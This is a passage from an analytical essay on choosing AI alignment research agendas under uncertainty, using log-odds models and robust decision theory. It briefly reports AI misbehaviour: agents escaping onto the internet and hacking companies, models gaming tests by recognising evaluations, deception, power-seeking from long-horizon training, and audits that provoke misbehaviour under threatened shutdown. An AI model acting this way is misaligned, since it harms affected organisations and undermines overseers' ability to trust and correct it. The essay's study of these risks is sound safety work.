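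The comparison with cryptography also assumes that the easy and hard cases involve the same kind of system. At level 9 of Sammy Martin's scale, alignment requires an alternative to deep learning. A theory of how to build that alternative would do little for a company whose existing model needed slightly better oversight, unless the company was willing to build a new system. Solutions to hard cases carry over to easy ones most reliably when researchers make the problem harder by giving up a resource, such as interpretability tools, while keeping the same type of system.

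### Soares's complaint and the need for an early start

In a companion essay, also from 2022, Soares described what he considers the central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, but its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Evolution selected people's ancestors for leaving descendants, but people did not adopt that goal once they could reason abstractly, and they invented contraception.

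He then reviewed about a dozen plans for alignment and concluded that nearly all of them assumed this difficulty away or addressed a different problem. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", rather than failure because the problem was too hard. He wrote most of the other researchers' lines in these discussions himself, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. His review is therefore better evidence of what he thinks a solution must do than of what the other plans could achieve.

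Soares thinks alignment is roughly as hard as mastering other scientific fields, though many people believe he considers it extraordinarily difficult. This doesn't change the chance of success on the logistic curve, but it is a more hopeful explanation for a low chance, because someone can still do the missing work.

That work might be slow. Soares expected the theoretical research he liked best to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. He suggested that early breakthroughs might shorten this by leading to others, or that fifty people might find something that three to six had missed. A century of work by three to six people is 300–600 person-years, and even the lowest estimate of the work already done on alignment is several thousand. If hundreds of people could share the work, they might finish in a year or two. The argument for an early start therefore depends on how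 many steps have to be done one after another.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) describes the same limit for technology in general. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour or the means to divide it up, coordinate it and combine the results.

A long lead time is a reason to start research early only if there is still time to finish. Suppose a theory of alignment needs three advances, each of which takes five years and builds on the one before. If dangerous AI is twenty years away, researchers must start within five years, probably before anyone knows whether the theory is necessary. If it is ten years away, they could not finish in time even if they started today.

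### The reply from researchers who iterate

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. For instance, they can already study small-scale models of alignment failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time.

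In *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to Wentworth, Beren Millidge argues that aligning a powerful AI at the first attempt is nearly hopeless, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without testing their ideas against reality. He would rather make trial and error possible in more worlds. For example, developers could test systems inside secure simulations, or keep some checks out of training entirely and abandon any model that fails them.

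In the shared example, moving 3.6 percentage points of probability from the hard scenario to the intermediate one would gain as much as the long shot. That amounts to a 12% chance of turning a hard scenario into an intermediate one, so Millidge's proposal is also a kind of long shot, and the 12% needs a defence. He admits that whether trial and error can be done safely may be a fact about the world that nobody can change, but he doubts that every method of making it safer would fail.

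Wentworth mainly worries that iteration can hide faults instead of removing them. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers make the program fail silently, so the number falls but customers are no better off. He thinks that training an AI on people's approval has the same effect. Millidge responds with an idea from statistics, where researchers who run many tests demand stronger evidence from each. Developers could likewise examine a model more strictly the more rounds of correction it had been through.

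The two sides were still arguing in October 2025. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms considered an extremely careful project that tries to make a roughly human-level AI fully corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Thinking out loud, he guessed that a sudden jump in ability had a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about the goal a 70% chance, which left about an 11% chance of success. Wentworth, who also thought the project would probably fail, replied that developers can train an AI by rewarding it for appearing to search its own mind for schemes, but cannot check that it really does so.

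Even so, the difference between 11% and 1% matters a lot for steady work. If the hard scenario started at 11%, a reliable improvement of 0.5 log-odds would add 1.81 points instead of 0.19, while the long shot's gain would rise only from 1.77 to 2.51. People who disagree about iteration should therefore disagree much more about the value of steady work than about the value of long shots.

A newer reply to the lead-time argument is that AI will do the slow work. Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that he used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence, but now thinks this is the wrong question. Like Jan Leike, he would first build AIs that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing almost all of his team's research code and could run many standard experiments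 mostly by itself.

Mathematics now provides strong evidence that AI can shorten theoretical work. *AI #196* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. An estimate that a theoretical problem would take a few people a century is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take with AI help.

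But a computer can check a proof, and much of the theory Soares wants consists of finding the right concepts, which no computer can check. Similarly, Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can test by experiment or formal methods, but more worried about conceptual research, where the main test is whether people find it convincing. Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though much of its oversight work focused on them. He hopes to get around this by automating the measurable parts first.

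Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger supports automation but gives several reasons in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for people to work on the hard parts now. Automation will be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when they reach those parts. If they have never worked on the hard parts, they will not know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to judge its results. And in a race between companies, even a fast automated researcher may run out of time. These reasons still hold after the Riemann proof, because they are more about choosing and judging the work than doing it.

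### What pessimists now recommend

Some of the people who consider success least likely no longer put technical research first. In 2023, MIRI made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It kept some alignment research but had become more pessimistic that the work would succeed in time without help from policy. MIRI (2025) said in December that its governance team was working out how to stop the development of superintelligence and talking to policymakers about it. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe was the most likely result if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods.

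This is a marked change from 2022, when Soares said global regulation "can't be done", although he encouraged people to prove him wrong. He expected the world to need a technical solution in any case.

A halt and a long shot can support each other. If researchers have only a 20% chance of getting enough time to finish, the long shot's gain falls from 1.77 points to 0.35. A halt that raised that chance to 60% would triple the gain, even if the research were no better.

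Both sides can cite events from 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies. Developers need visible failures like these in order to iterate, but they cannot learn from another company's failures if they are not told about them. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the incidents were much worse.

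Supporters of a halt disagree about tactics. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to the writer Scott Alexander, who supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to making "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" the main or only strategy. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks the two positions differ less in practice than they first appear to.

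Carlsmith suggests that enhanced human researchers might be able to solve alignment if neither ordinary people nor AIs at their level can. One way to create such researchers is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. They might have human values from the start, but Carlsmith worries that this option too would require a long delay in AI development.

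### Which work on hard scenarios to choose

The case is weakest for small, dependable improvements that help only when alignment is hard, because they leave the problem too far from solved to raise the chance of success much. A theoretical long shot deserves funding if its researchers can explain how success would solve a large part of the problem and if it doesn't depend on the same assumption as the other long shots. An organisation should be wary of funding one merely because it is ambitious or unusual.

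Early work is most justified on problems where AI labour will be hardest to use later. People can start now by stating the central problems precisely enough that a person or an AI can test a proposed answer. Waiting does less harm when a problem is already clearly stated and has a reliable test, because automated researchers may soon solve it much faster than people could today.

Hubinger's plans for "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, are a practical example of this. He is most worried about training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as in running a business, because this may reward them for gathering resources and power. In late 2025 he thought that companies had done little of this training, but that researchers could probably already reproduce the problem on purpose. Such experiments let people test solutions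 before they need them. They are also useful in the intermediate scenario and could help persuade governments that the danger is real. Their weakness, which Wentworth identified, is that a fault researchers have built themselves may be easier to find than one that a capable AI is hiding.

The time left matters more for some of these choices than for others. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years can still support the experiments, which may produce results in months. They should give much less support to a theory that needs fifteen years, unless they see a realistic way to delay dangerous AI that long.

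## What happens when the estimated odds are wrong

In the shared example, the intermediate specialist raises the overall chance of success by 1.99 percentage points, and the long shot at a breakthrough in the hard scenario raises it by 1.77. An organisation that trusted these figures would fund the specialist. But the specialist's lead depends on assuming a 50% chance of success in the intermediate scenario, and nobody knows the true chance. If it is really 5%, the specialist adds only 0.42 points and the broad agenda 0.26. The long shot still adds 1.77 because it doesn't depend on the intermediate scenario, which makes it more than four times as good as either of the others.

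### Which numbers matter most

The table below varies the estimated odds and keeps the agendas the same. The broad agenda adds 0.1 log-odds in every scenario, the specialist agenda adds 0.2 in the intermediate scenario, and the long shot has a 10% chance of adding 5 in the hard scenario. The table gives gains in percentage points.

| Change to the example | Broad agenda | Intermediate specialist | Long shot |
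|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| Intermediate scenario starts at 20% | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| Intermediate scenario starts at 5% | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.77 |
| All three scenarios equally likely | 0.90 | 1.66 | 1.97 |
| Hard scenario starts at 0.1% | 1.03 | 1.99 | 0.39 |
| Intermediate at 5% and hard at 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

With everything else fixed, the specialist comes first only if the intermediate scenario's chance of success is between about 31% and 65%. Someone undecided between 50% and 5% would have to be about 86% sure of the 50% before preferring the specialist. If all three scenarios are equally likely, the long shot comes out ahead even if nothing else changes.

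The long shot is no safer from wrong estimates. If the chance of success in the hard scenario starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the same breakthrough raises it only to 13%, and the overall gain falls to 0.39 percentage points. It is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance before anyone has built the system.

Even with odds this uncertain, the broad agenda comes last in five of the six rows and first in none. It overtakes the specialist only if the intermediate scenario's chance of success is below about 1.3% or above about 98%, and a scenario with such odds is hardly intermediate. In this example, not knowing the odds is therefore a weak reason to choose a broad agenda, at least for an organisation willing to assign probabilities to the possible odds. Decision rules that avoid probabilities could give a different answer.

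### How far apart informed estimates are

In 2023, Chris Olah described a nearly even spread of opinion within Anthropic. This did not reassure him, because a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying.

Estimates of the overall risk still cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10–20%.

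People who work on the problem full time do not agree much more closely. Before a 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25%, but the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. Most people at such a meeting already think the risk is serious, so estimates among all experts probably vary more.

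Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, both of Anthropic, have written about the difficulty of alignment itself, which such risk figures only partly reflect.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about misbehaviour in models trained heavily by reinforcement learning. By January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly. His main evidence was automated auditing. In these tests, one AI puts the tested model in a situation such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave, and another AI judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure over six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too.

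A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Leike's team removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He calls the measure very imperfect, and still thinks aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

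In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem from each of three ways training might produce a misaligned model: 5–10% from training on text alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned persona, and 20–25% from training on long tasks that reward gaining power. Almost two years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he lowered the figure for text alone to 1–5% but gave no new figures for the other two.

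If the three problems are independent and his other estimates haven't changed, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic fell from 32–43% to 29–39%. The total changed little despite nearly two years of mostly good news, because the clearest news was about the problem he had always considered least likely, and because he thought developers had barely begun to train models on long tasks.

Hubinger, by then the leader of Anthropic's alignment science team, was blunter in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track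 to" solve the problem.

David Dalrymple has lowered his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate comes closest to the example's "chance of success without further work" because, as Transformer notes, it assumes no further progress on alignment. By contrast, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

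If Dalrymple's figures described a single scenario, the revision alone would lower the chance of failure from about 45% to 6.5%, and under the formula a small advance in that scenario would do only a quarter as much good as before. An estimate of extinction is a crude stand-in for the chance that alignment fails, but a looser reading would hardly make the numbers more certain.

Disagreements this large also weaken the earlier argument that optimists and pessimists should aim at the same place. That argument compared small, dependable improvements. The optimist and the pessimist both gave the intermediate scenario a 15% probability, so the intermediate specialist is worth 0.75 points to each of them. But if both believe the long shot has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, it is worth 0.29 points to the optimist, who gives the hard scenario a 5% probability, and 4.72 to the pessimist, who gives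 it 80%, so they should make different choices.

### Assuming a convenient scenario

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the practice of planning as if a scenario were true because one's own work would succeed in it. Researchers may be tempted to do this when the odds look bad or unknowable. If the scenario is false, everyone is doomed anyway, so the assumption seems to do no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that even if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once. In practice, people encounter another discouraging fact, assume it away for the same reason, and lose count of how many assumptions they have made.

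The loss grows quickly with the number of assumptions. If five independent assumptions each have an even chance of being true, all five hold about 3% of the time. An agenda that would add 30 percentage points if they all held then has an expected value of 0.94 points, slightly less than the broad agenda in the original example. The loss is smaller when the assumptions tend to be true together. If one being true made each of the other four 90% likely, independently of each other, all five would hold 33% of the time. Both calculations require writing the assumptions down first.

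Yudkowsky also argued that such desperate schemes use up effort that could have gone into the problem as it really appears to be, and that they are usually harmful in themselves. If humanity did survive, he expected it to be because people had faced the bad odds honestly and were ready to take advantage when something unexpectedly went right. He doubted that anyone would have planned for that particular miracle.

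In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) recommended much the same strategy but wanted a more hopeful way to think about it. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player looks for "outs", the draws that could still win the game, and plays so that drawing one of them would be enough. Ladish distinguished convenient assumptions from steps that must work for people to avoid extinction. Any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, so a researcher can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen in time.

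A plan that needs five independent steps to succeed, each at even odds, works about 3% of the time, the same as a plan that rests on five independent assumptions at even odds. But work can improve the odds of a step. Raising one of the five from 50% to 80% raises the whole plan's chance from 3.1% to 5%, whereas an assumption about how the world already is stays at 50% whatever anyone does. So researchers should be able to say which of the things their plan depends on could become more likely through their work.

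Several commenters thought the comparison to a card game was misleading. A player can often work out which cards would help, but researchers do not know all their outs. They may mistake a dead end for an out, or spoil one they never noticed. Ladish agreed that outs were hard to find, admitted knowing of none at the time, and described working on things that an out might require.

Another commenter pointed out that a losing card player may still win if the next few turns go less badly than expected. A player hoping for that should usually make generally good moves instead of preparing for one particular card. This is a reasonable argument for broad agendas, but only if things turn out so much better than expected that modest help is enough.

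### Aiming at a scenario without believing in it

Some researchers target a scenario they think is unlikely. Buck Shlegeris advises pessimists to work on scenarios better than they expect, which sounds a lot like the habit Yudkowsky criticised. But that habit leaves the scenario's probability out of the calculation. If the intermediate scenario is true, the specialist raises the chance of success by 4.98 points. A researcher who assumes the scenario is true counts all 4.98, while one who only targets it multiplies by its 40% probability and counts 1.99. The formula already includes this discount, so Yudkowsky's objection does not refute it.

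The objection does apply to people who leave out some of their assumptions. Calling a scenario "intermediate" can hide further conditions, such as that the research will be ready in time, that developers will use it, and that no model will learn to defeat it. If these three conditions are independent, each has an even chance of holding, and the estimates do not already include them, the specialist's 1.99 points fall to 0.25. The broad agenda probably depends on some of the same conditions, so its figure would fall too, and an organisation has to check both.

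An organisation can also switch between scenarios to suit its argument. One reader of Olah's reply in 2023 argued that, with an even spread across scenarios, Anthropic could answer any objection to building larger models by appealing to a different possible world. This is a fair worry about any method that uses several scenarios. Writing the probabilities down before comparing projects, and then using the same ones for every project, would partly address it.

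### Scoring by log-odds

Yudkowsky proposed instead to judge work by how much it adds to the log-odds of humanity's survival, a quantity he half-jokingly called dignity. Doubling a tiny chance of survival adds one bit, or about 0.69 in the natural logarithms used here. One commenter noticed that this scoring gives people much less reason to assume a convenient scenario, because work no longer scores better near the middle of the curve.

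To score an agenda this way, multiply the log-odds it adds in each scenario by that scenario's probability and add up the results.

| Agenda | Gain in overall chance of success | Average log-odds added |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate specialist | 1.99 points | 0.08 |
| Long shot | 1.77 points | 0.15 |
| Broad | 1.06 points | 0.10 |
| Hard specialist | 0.50 points | 0.30 |

The broad agenda now ranks above the intermediate specialist instead of below it. The hard specialist, which reliably adds 1.0 log-odds in the hard scenario, moves from last place to first. Log-odds scoring therefore favors breadth more than the earlier scoring did, but it favors steady work on the hardest scenario much more.

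The order changed because we averaged the log-odds of separate scenarios. If we instead average the chances of success and then convert the result to log-odds, the specialist agenda adds 0.08 and the broad agenda 0.04, which restores the old order. A higher overall chance always means higher log-odds, so this method always gives the same ranking as the overall chances.

A commenter objected that averaging log-odds makes choices inconsistent when they involve lotteries. For example, a coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% overall, so it is better than a flat 0.5% chance. But averaging the log-odds of the two results gives the coin toss a score of about −5.75, which is worse than the flat chance's −5.29. The preferred option depends on whether someone calculates the log-odds before or after the toss, although the chance of survival is the same.

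The same commenter saw that scoring by log-odds could make people avoid information. Before the toss, the chance is 0.55%, which gives log-odds of about −5.20. Learning the result lowers the average score to −5.75, even though it changes nobody's prospects and might help people plan. An organisation that scored itself this way could prefer not to find out how hard alignment is, which would be a serious fault in a guide to choosing research.

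Yudkowsky defended log-odds only as a short-term guide, and agreed that people should maximise the actual probability of survival in the long run. He compared the situation to gambling, where someone who expects many more rounds should not risk all their money on a 51% chance of doubling it, because a loss would end the game. Similarly, log-odds are a sensible target when the chance of success is low and people expect more chances to raise the log-odds, but no opportunity to raise the probability a lot at once.

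In the shared example, which agenda is worth more depends on those later gains. Suppose other research adds 4.6 log-odds in every scenario before anyone builds a dangerous system, raising the chance of success to 50% in the hard scenario and 99% in the intermediate one. The broad agenda would then add 0.79 percentage points and the specialist agenda 0.07, so ranking the two by log-odds gives the right order. Without that progress, the specialist agenda adds almost twice as much as the broad one. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years should therefore compare agendas by percentage points.

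One commenter argued that a pessimist who expects to keep gaining log-odds should already think success is likely. The example avoids this problem because its 1% is the chance without further work. But Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate in 2022 already allowed for the work he expected people to do, so he could not also expect that work to move humanity off the bottom of the curve. He could still recommend pursuing log-odds as preparation in case his estimate was wrong, but that is a weaker reason than the gambler has.

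## Whether each agenda must be robust or only the whole set

People who do not trust their estimates of the odds often diversify, as an investor does by holding different shares without expecting each one to do well in every market. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) applied this idea to alignment. It counted a line of research as worthwhile if it helped the field cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI. MIRI's controversial work met this standard because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

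An unusual assumption may be unlikely to be true, so covering it is not always worth the money. But if a set of narrow agendas can cover every scenario, people who favour broad agendas need to explain what the breadth of each one adds.

### Why investors diversify

Investors dislike variance, the spread of returns around their average, and can reduce it by holding different shares, because the returns on those shares are imperfectly correlated. In a short biography of the economist Harry Markowitz, David Henderson gives the example of Exxon and General Motors. If one share tends to rise when the other falls, an investor who holds both can earn a high return with less risk than either carries alone.

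Suppose two shares have the same expected return and variance, and their returns have correlation ρ. An investor who puts half their money in each, rather than all of it in one, gets the same expected return, but the variance is multiplied by (1 + ρ)/2. If the shares always move together, ρ is 1 and the variance stays the same. If they are uncorrelated, the variance halves, and if they always move in opposite directions, it falls to zero.

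Markowitz pointed out in *Portfolio Selection* that for an investor who cares only about expected return, some undiversified portfolio is always at least as good as any diversified one. He rejected maximizing expected return as a rule for investing because diversification is sensible and people practise it. He was surely right for most investors, since losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help.

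This reason doesn't apply to someone who only wants the highest probability of a good outcome, because one more percentage point is worth the same to them whichever scenario it comes from. In the shared example, funding the intermediate specialist adds 1.99 points and funding the long shot adds 1.77. If each agenda gets half the money, and this produces half the specialist's gain in log-odds and half the long shot's chance of a breakthrough, the total gain is about 1.88 points. Splitting the money makes the result depend less on which scenario is true, but it gives a lower overall chance of success than funding only the specialist.

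Even when one success is enough, as with the long shots, approaches that share an assumption can all fail together. But approaches can rest on different assumptions without any of them helping at every level of difficulty.

### Two specialists against one broad agenda

A second invented example has only two scenarios, which are equally likely. An organisation can spend its budget on specialist A, specialist B or a broad agenda. The payoffs are the percentage points that the whole budget would add to the chance of success in each scenario, and half the budget buys half as much. (Diminishing returns would make splitting more attractive.)

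Three decision rules can rank the options:

- **Expected value** is the probability-weighted average used so far.
- **Maximin** compares only the worst payoffs and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest.
- **Minimax regret** compares each payoff with the best that any option could have achieved in the same scenario. The shortfall is the regret, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

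| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Specialist B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Broad agenda | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Even split between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the last row, the best choice depends on the rule. Either specialist has a higher expected value than the broad agenda, but the broad agenda is best under maximin and minimax regret. That would be true even if its payoff were only 0.1 in each scenario, because its worst payoff would still be above the specialists' worst of zero, and its largest regret would be 9.9 compared with their 10.

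Once the organisation can split its budget, the broad agenda is not the best choice under any of the three rules. The even split yields more in both scenarios, so it is better regardless of their probabilities. The broad agenda has to yield more than 5 to be worth choosing. If it yielded 6 in each scenario, it would be the best choice under all three rules.

Whether to split still depends on the rule. If scenario 1 had a probability of 51%, specialist A would have an expected value of 5.1, and someone who maximised expected value would put everything into it. The even split would still be best under maximin and minimax regret.

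The threshold of 5 comes from what the specialist agendas yield. Matching the broad agenda in scenario 1 takes 40% of the budget, spent on A, and matching it in scenario 2 takes another 40%, spent on B. The organisation loses the remaining 20% by choosing the broad agenda. In general, if A yields *a* in its scenario, B yields *b* in its own, and the broad agenda yields *x* in both, some split beats the broad agenda in both scenarios whenever *x/a* + *x/b* is less than 1. If B yielded only 2, the sum would be 2.4, and no split could match the broad agenda in both scenarios.

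Breadth also becomes more valuable as the number of scenarios grows. With three equally likely scenarios and a specialised agenda for each, splitting effort evenly among them yields 3.3 in every scenario, so a broad agenda that yields 4 is better. An organisation should therefore ask how many specialised agendas it would need to replace one broad agenda.

In the shared example, two specialist agendas would be enough to match the broad agenda in the intermediate and hard scenarios. The broad agenda adds 0.1 log-odds in every scenario. The intermediate specialist would match this in the intermediate scenario with half the budget, and the hard specialist would match it in the hard scenario with a tenth. An organisation that gave 90% of its budget to the intermediate specialist and 10% to the hard one would gain 1.83 points overall, compared with 1.06 from the broad agenda. It would give up only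 the 0.03 points that the broad agenda gains in the easy scenario.

### One researcher and a whole field

A single researcher usually cannot divide a career between agendas and still be good at each. The option in the last row of the table is therefore not available to them, and a broad agenda looks best to anyone who wants to avoid a wasted career. The economist Charles Manski imagines a similar problem in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009). A disease will kill everyone who goes untreated. Only one of two possible treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Each patient has to gamble on one treatment, but a health agency can give each treatment to half the population and be certain that half will survive.

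Alignment differs from this case because everyone shares the outcome. Manski notes the same limit for climate policy, where emissions anywhere affect the whole planet. A field that splits its research adds five percentage points to everyone's chance of success in either scenario, rather than saving half the world.

Suppose two researchers face the payoffs in the table. If both choose the broad agenda, they add 8 points in each scenario. If one works on A and the other on B, they add 10. Each specialist may achieve nothing, but together they are certain to do more good than if both had chosen the broad agenda.

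Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, identify a general form of this problem. They distinguish wanting the world to go well from wanting to make a difference oneself. People with the second desire who are also averse to risk can prefer options that are worse for the world, and a group of such people can defeat its own aims. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the option with the higher overall chance of success is better for the world. A researcher who turns it down to be more certain of having helped leaves other people less safe.

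The two researchers still have to avoid both choosing A, because that would add 20 points in one scenario and none in the other. A large field needs little coordination to avoid this kind of imbalance. If a hundred researchers each chose between the specialist agendas by tossing a coin, each agenda would get at least 40 of them about 96% of the time. That is enough to match or beat a hundred people on the broad agenda in both scenarios. In practice, researchers' choices depend on fashion and funding, so a real field could easily end up much more lopsided.

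### Robustness when probabilities are unknown

The best argument for robustness comes from research on decisions in which nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The method is for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them.

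The analysts use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures. They propose strategies, have the computer search for futures in which each one performs badly, then revise the strategies and repeat the search. They call a strategy robust if its regret, judged by several sets of values, is small across a wide range of futures.

The method builds on minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, but is meant to avoid its faults. Lempert and colleagues warn that a single unlikely but extreme scenario can determine the minimax choice, and that members of a group can manipulate the result by misreporting how much weight they give to different futures. They therefore assess performance across many futures and also identify those in which the chosen strategy would do poorly.

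They test a whole strategy, which can contain narrow parts. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination was preferable when severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. A subsidy could therefore belong in a robust policy without being the best policy by itself.

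Mogensen and Thorstad, both philosophers, also give the most careful defence of the underlying principle. A plan that is best under someone's best guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out, so it seems unwise to rely entirely on the guess. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different set of probabilities consistent with the evidence. Someone who follows a best guess listens to one member, and someone who plans for the worst expected result listens only to the most pessimistic.

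Robust satisficing takes more of the committee into account. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) advises decision-makers to ask what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. For the committee, this means choosing the option that the largest share of members consider good enough.

In the example with two scenarios, suppose the evidence allows any probability from 20% to 80% for scenario 1, and an expected gain of 4 points is good enough. Specialist A reaches 4 only if scenario 1 has a probability of at least 40%, which is true in two-thirds of that range. Specialist B is also good enough in two-thirds of the range. The broad agenda is good enough across the entire range, which is an advantage over either specialist.

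But the even split is also good enough across the whole range. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that when several options are good enough, people can choose between them on other grounds, such as by discarding any option that another one beats in every scenario. That rule would eliminate the broad agenda, which would also fail if the standard for "good enough" rose from 4 points to 5. The split would still satisfy everyone at that higher standard.

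### Objections to robust satisficing

Robust satisficing is supposed to work without settled probabilities, but measuring the "largest share" of a committee requires deciding how much each member counts. If the members are the probabilities from 20% to 80% and all count equally, their average is 50%, and the decision-maker seems to have a single probability after all.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. The weights would be probabilities if one member of the committee were right and nobody knew which. But the evidence may support no single probability, in which case the right attitude is to hold the whole range. The weights would then measure how widely the evidence supports an option, rather than how likely a member is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this might not persuade everyone, and that it is much less convincing when people count possible states of the world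 instead of sets of probabilities, because exactly one of those states is real.

The claim that an agenda helps "in every scenario" is usually of this weaker kind, since only one level of difficulty is the true one. An agenda's score then depends on how people divide the range of difficulty. The agenda that helps only at intermediate difficulty helps in one scenario out of three. If someone splits the intermediate scenario into an easier and a harder half, it helps in two out of four, though the agenda has not changed.

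It is also unclear why a committee should settle for "good enough" rather than choose the option that the most members consider best. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the second approach can split the vote. Suppose 60% of members prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone, but divide evenly between two versions of the combined policy. The tax then wins with 40%. Letting members approve every option that meets a fixed standard avoids this. Research agendas are especially prone to vote splitting because anyone can divide an agenda into several smaller ones.

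For a similar reason, Mogensen and Thorstad reject regret as the measure of what is good enough. In the example, a researcher choosing only between specialist A and the broad agenda would prefer A under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 4 and the broad agenda's is 6. If specialist B becomes available, A's largest regret rises to 10 and the researcher should switch to the broad agenda. It is odd that an option the researcher does not choose should change their mind. A fixed standard avoids this, but someone has to set it, and in this example whether the broad agenda passes depends on whether the standard is 4 or 5. They do not claim to have settled the matter, and think that voting methods that need no such standard might be better still.

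*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends robust methods differently, as practical procedures rather than definitions of the right choice. Someone can believe that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value and still expect an organisation to choose better by testing its plans against many scenarios. A full probability model may take too many resources to build, and it may fit a small amount of data so closely that it predicts badly. This defence answers the objection that people should simply maximise expected value, but it depends on robust methods leading to better choices in practice. There is little evidence that they do, since nobody has yet seen the long-term results of decisions made this way.

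Critics also complain that the methods repackage old rules such as maximin. The paper replies that much of the methods' value lies in the steps before the final choice, including the search for new options. In the example, those steps matter more than the rule. An organisation that compared A, B and the broad agenda would find the broad agenda the most robust. If it then searched for a better option, it would find the split.

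The paper is about institutions, which have the resources for this kind of analysis and usually deliberate in groups. Most can also divide a budget among several agendas. So the organisations best equipped to use robust methods have the least need for each agenda to be robust.

Lempert and colleagues say robustness appeals most to people who want to avoid losses as well as make gains. It appeals less to people who are dissatisfied with their current position, such as entrepreneurs, who may care most about the few scenarios that offer huge gains. A pessimist about alignment is in a similar position, because if the present course probably ends in catastrophe, there is little to protect by choosing an agenda that reliably helps a little.

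### When a field should still want broad agendas

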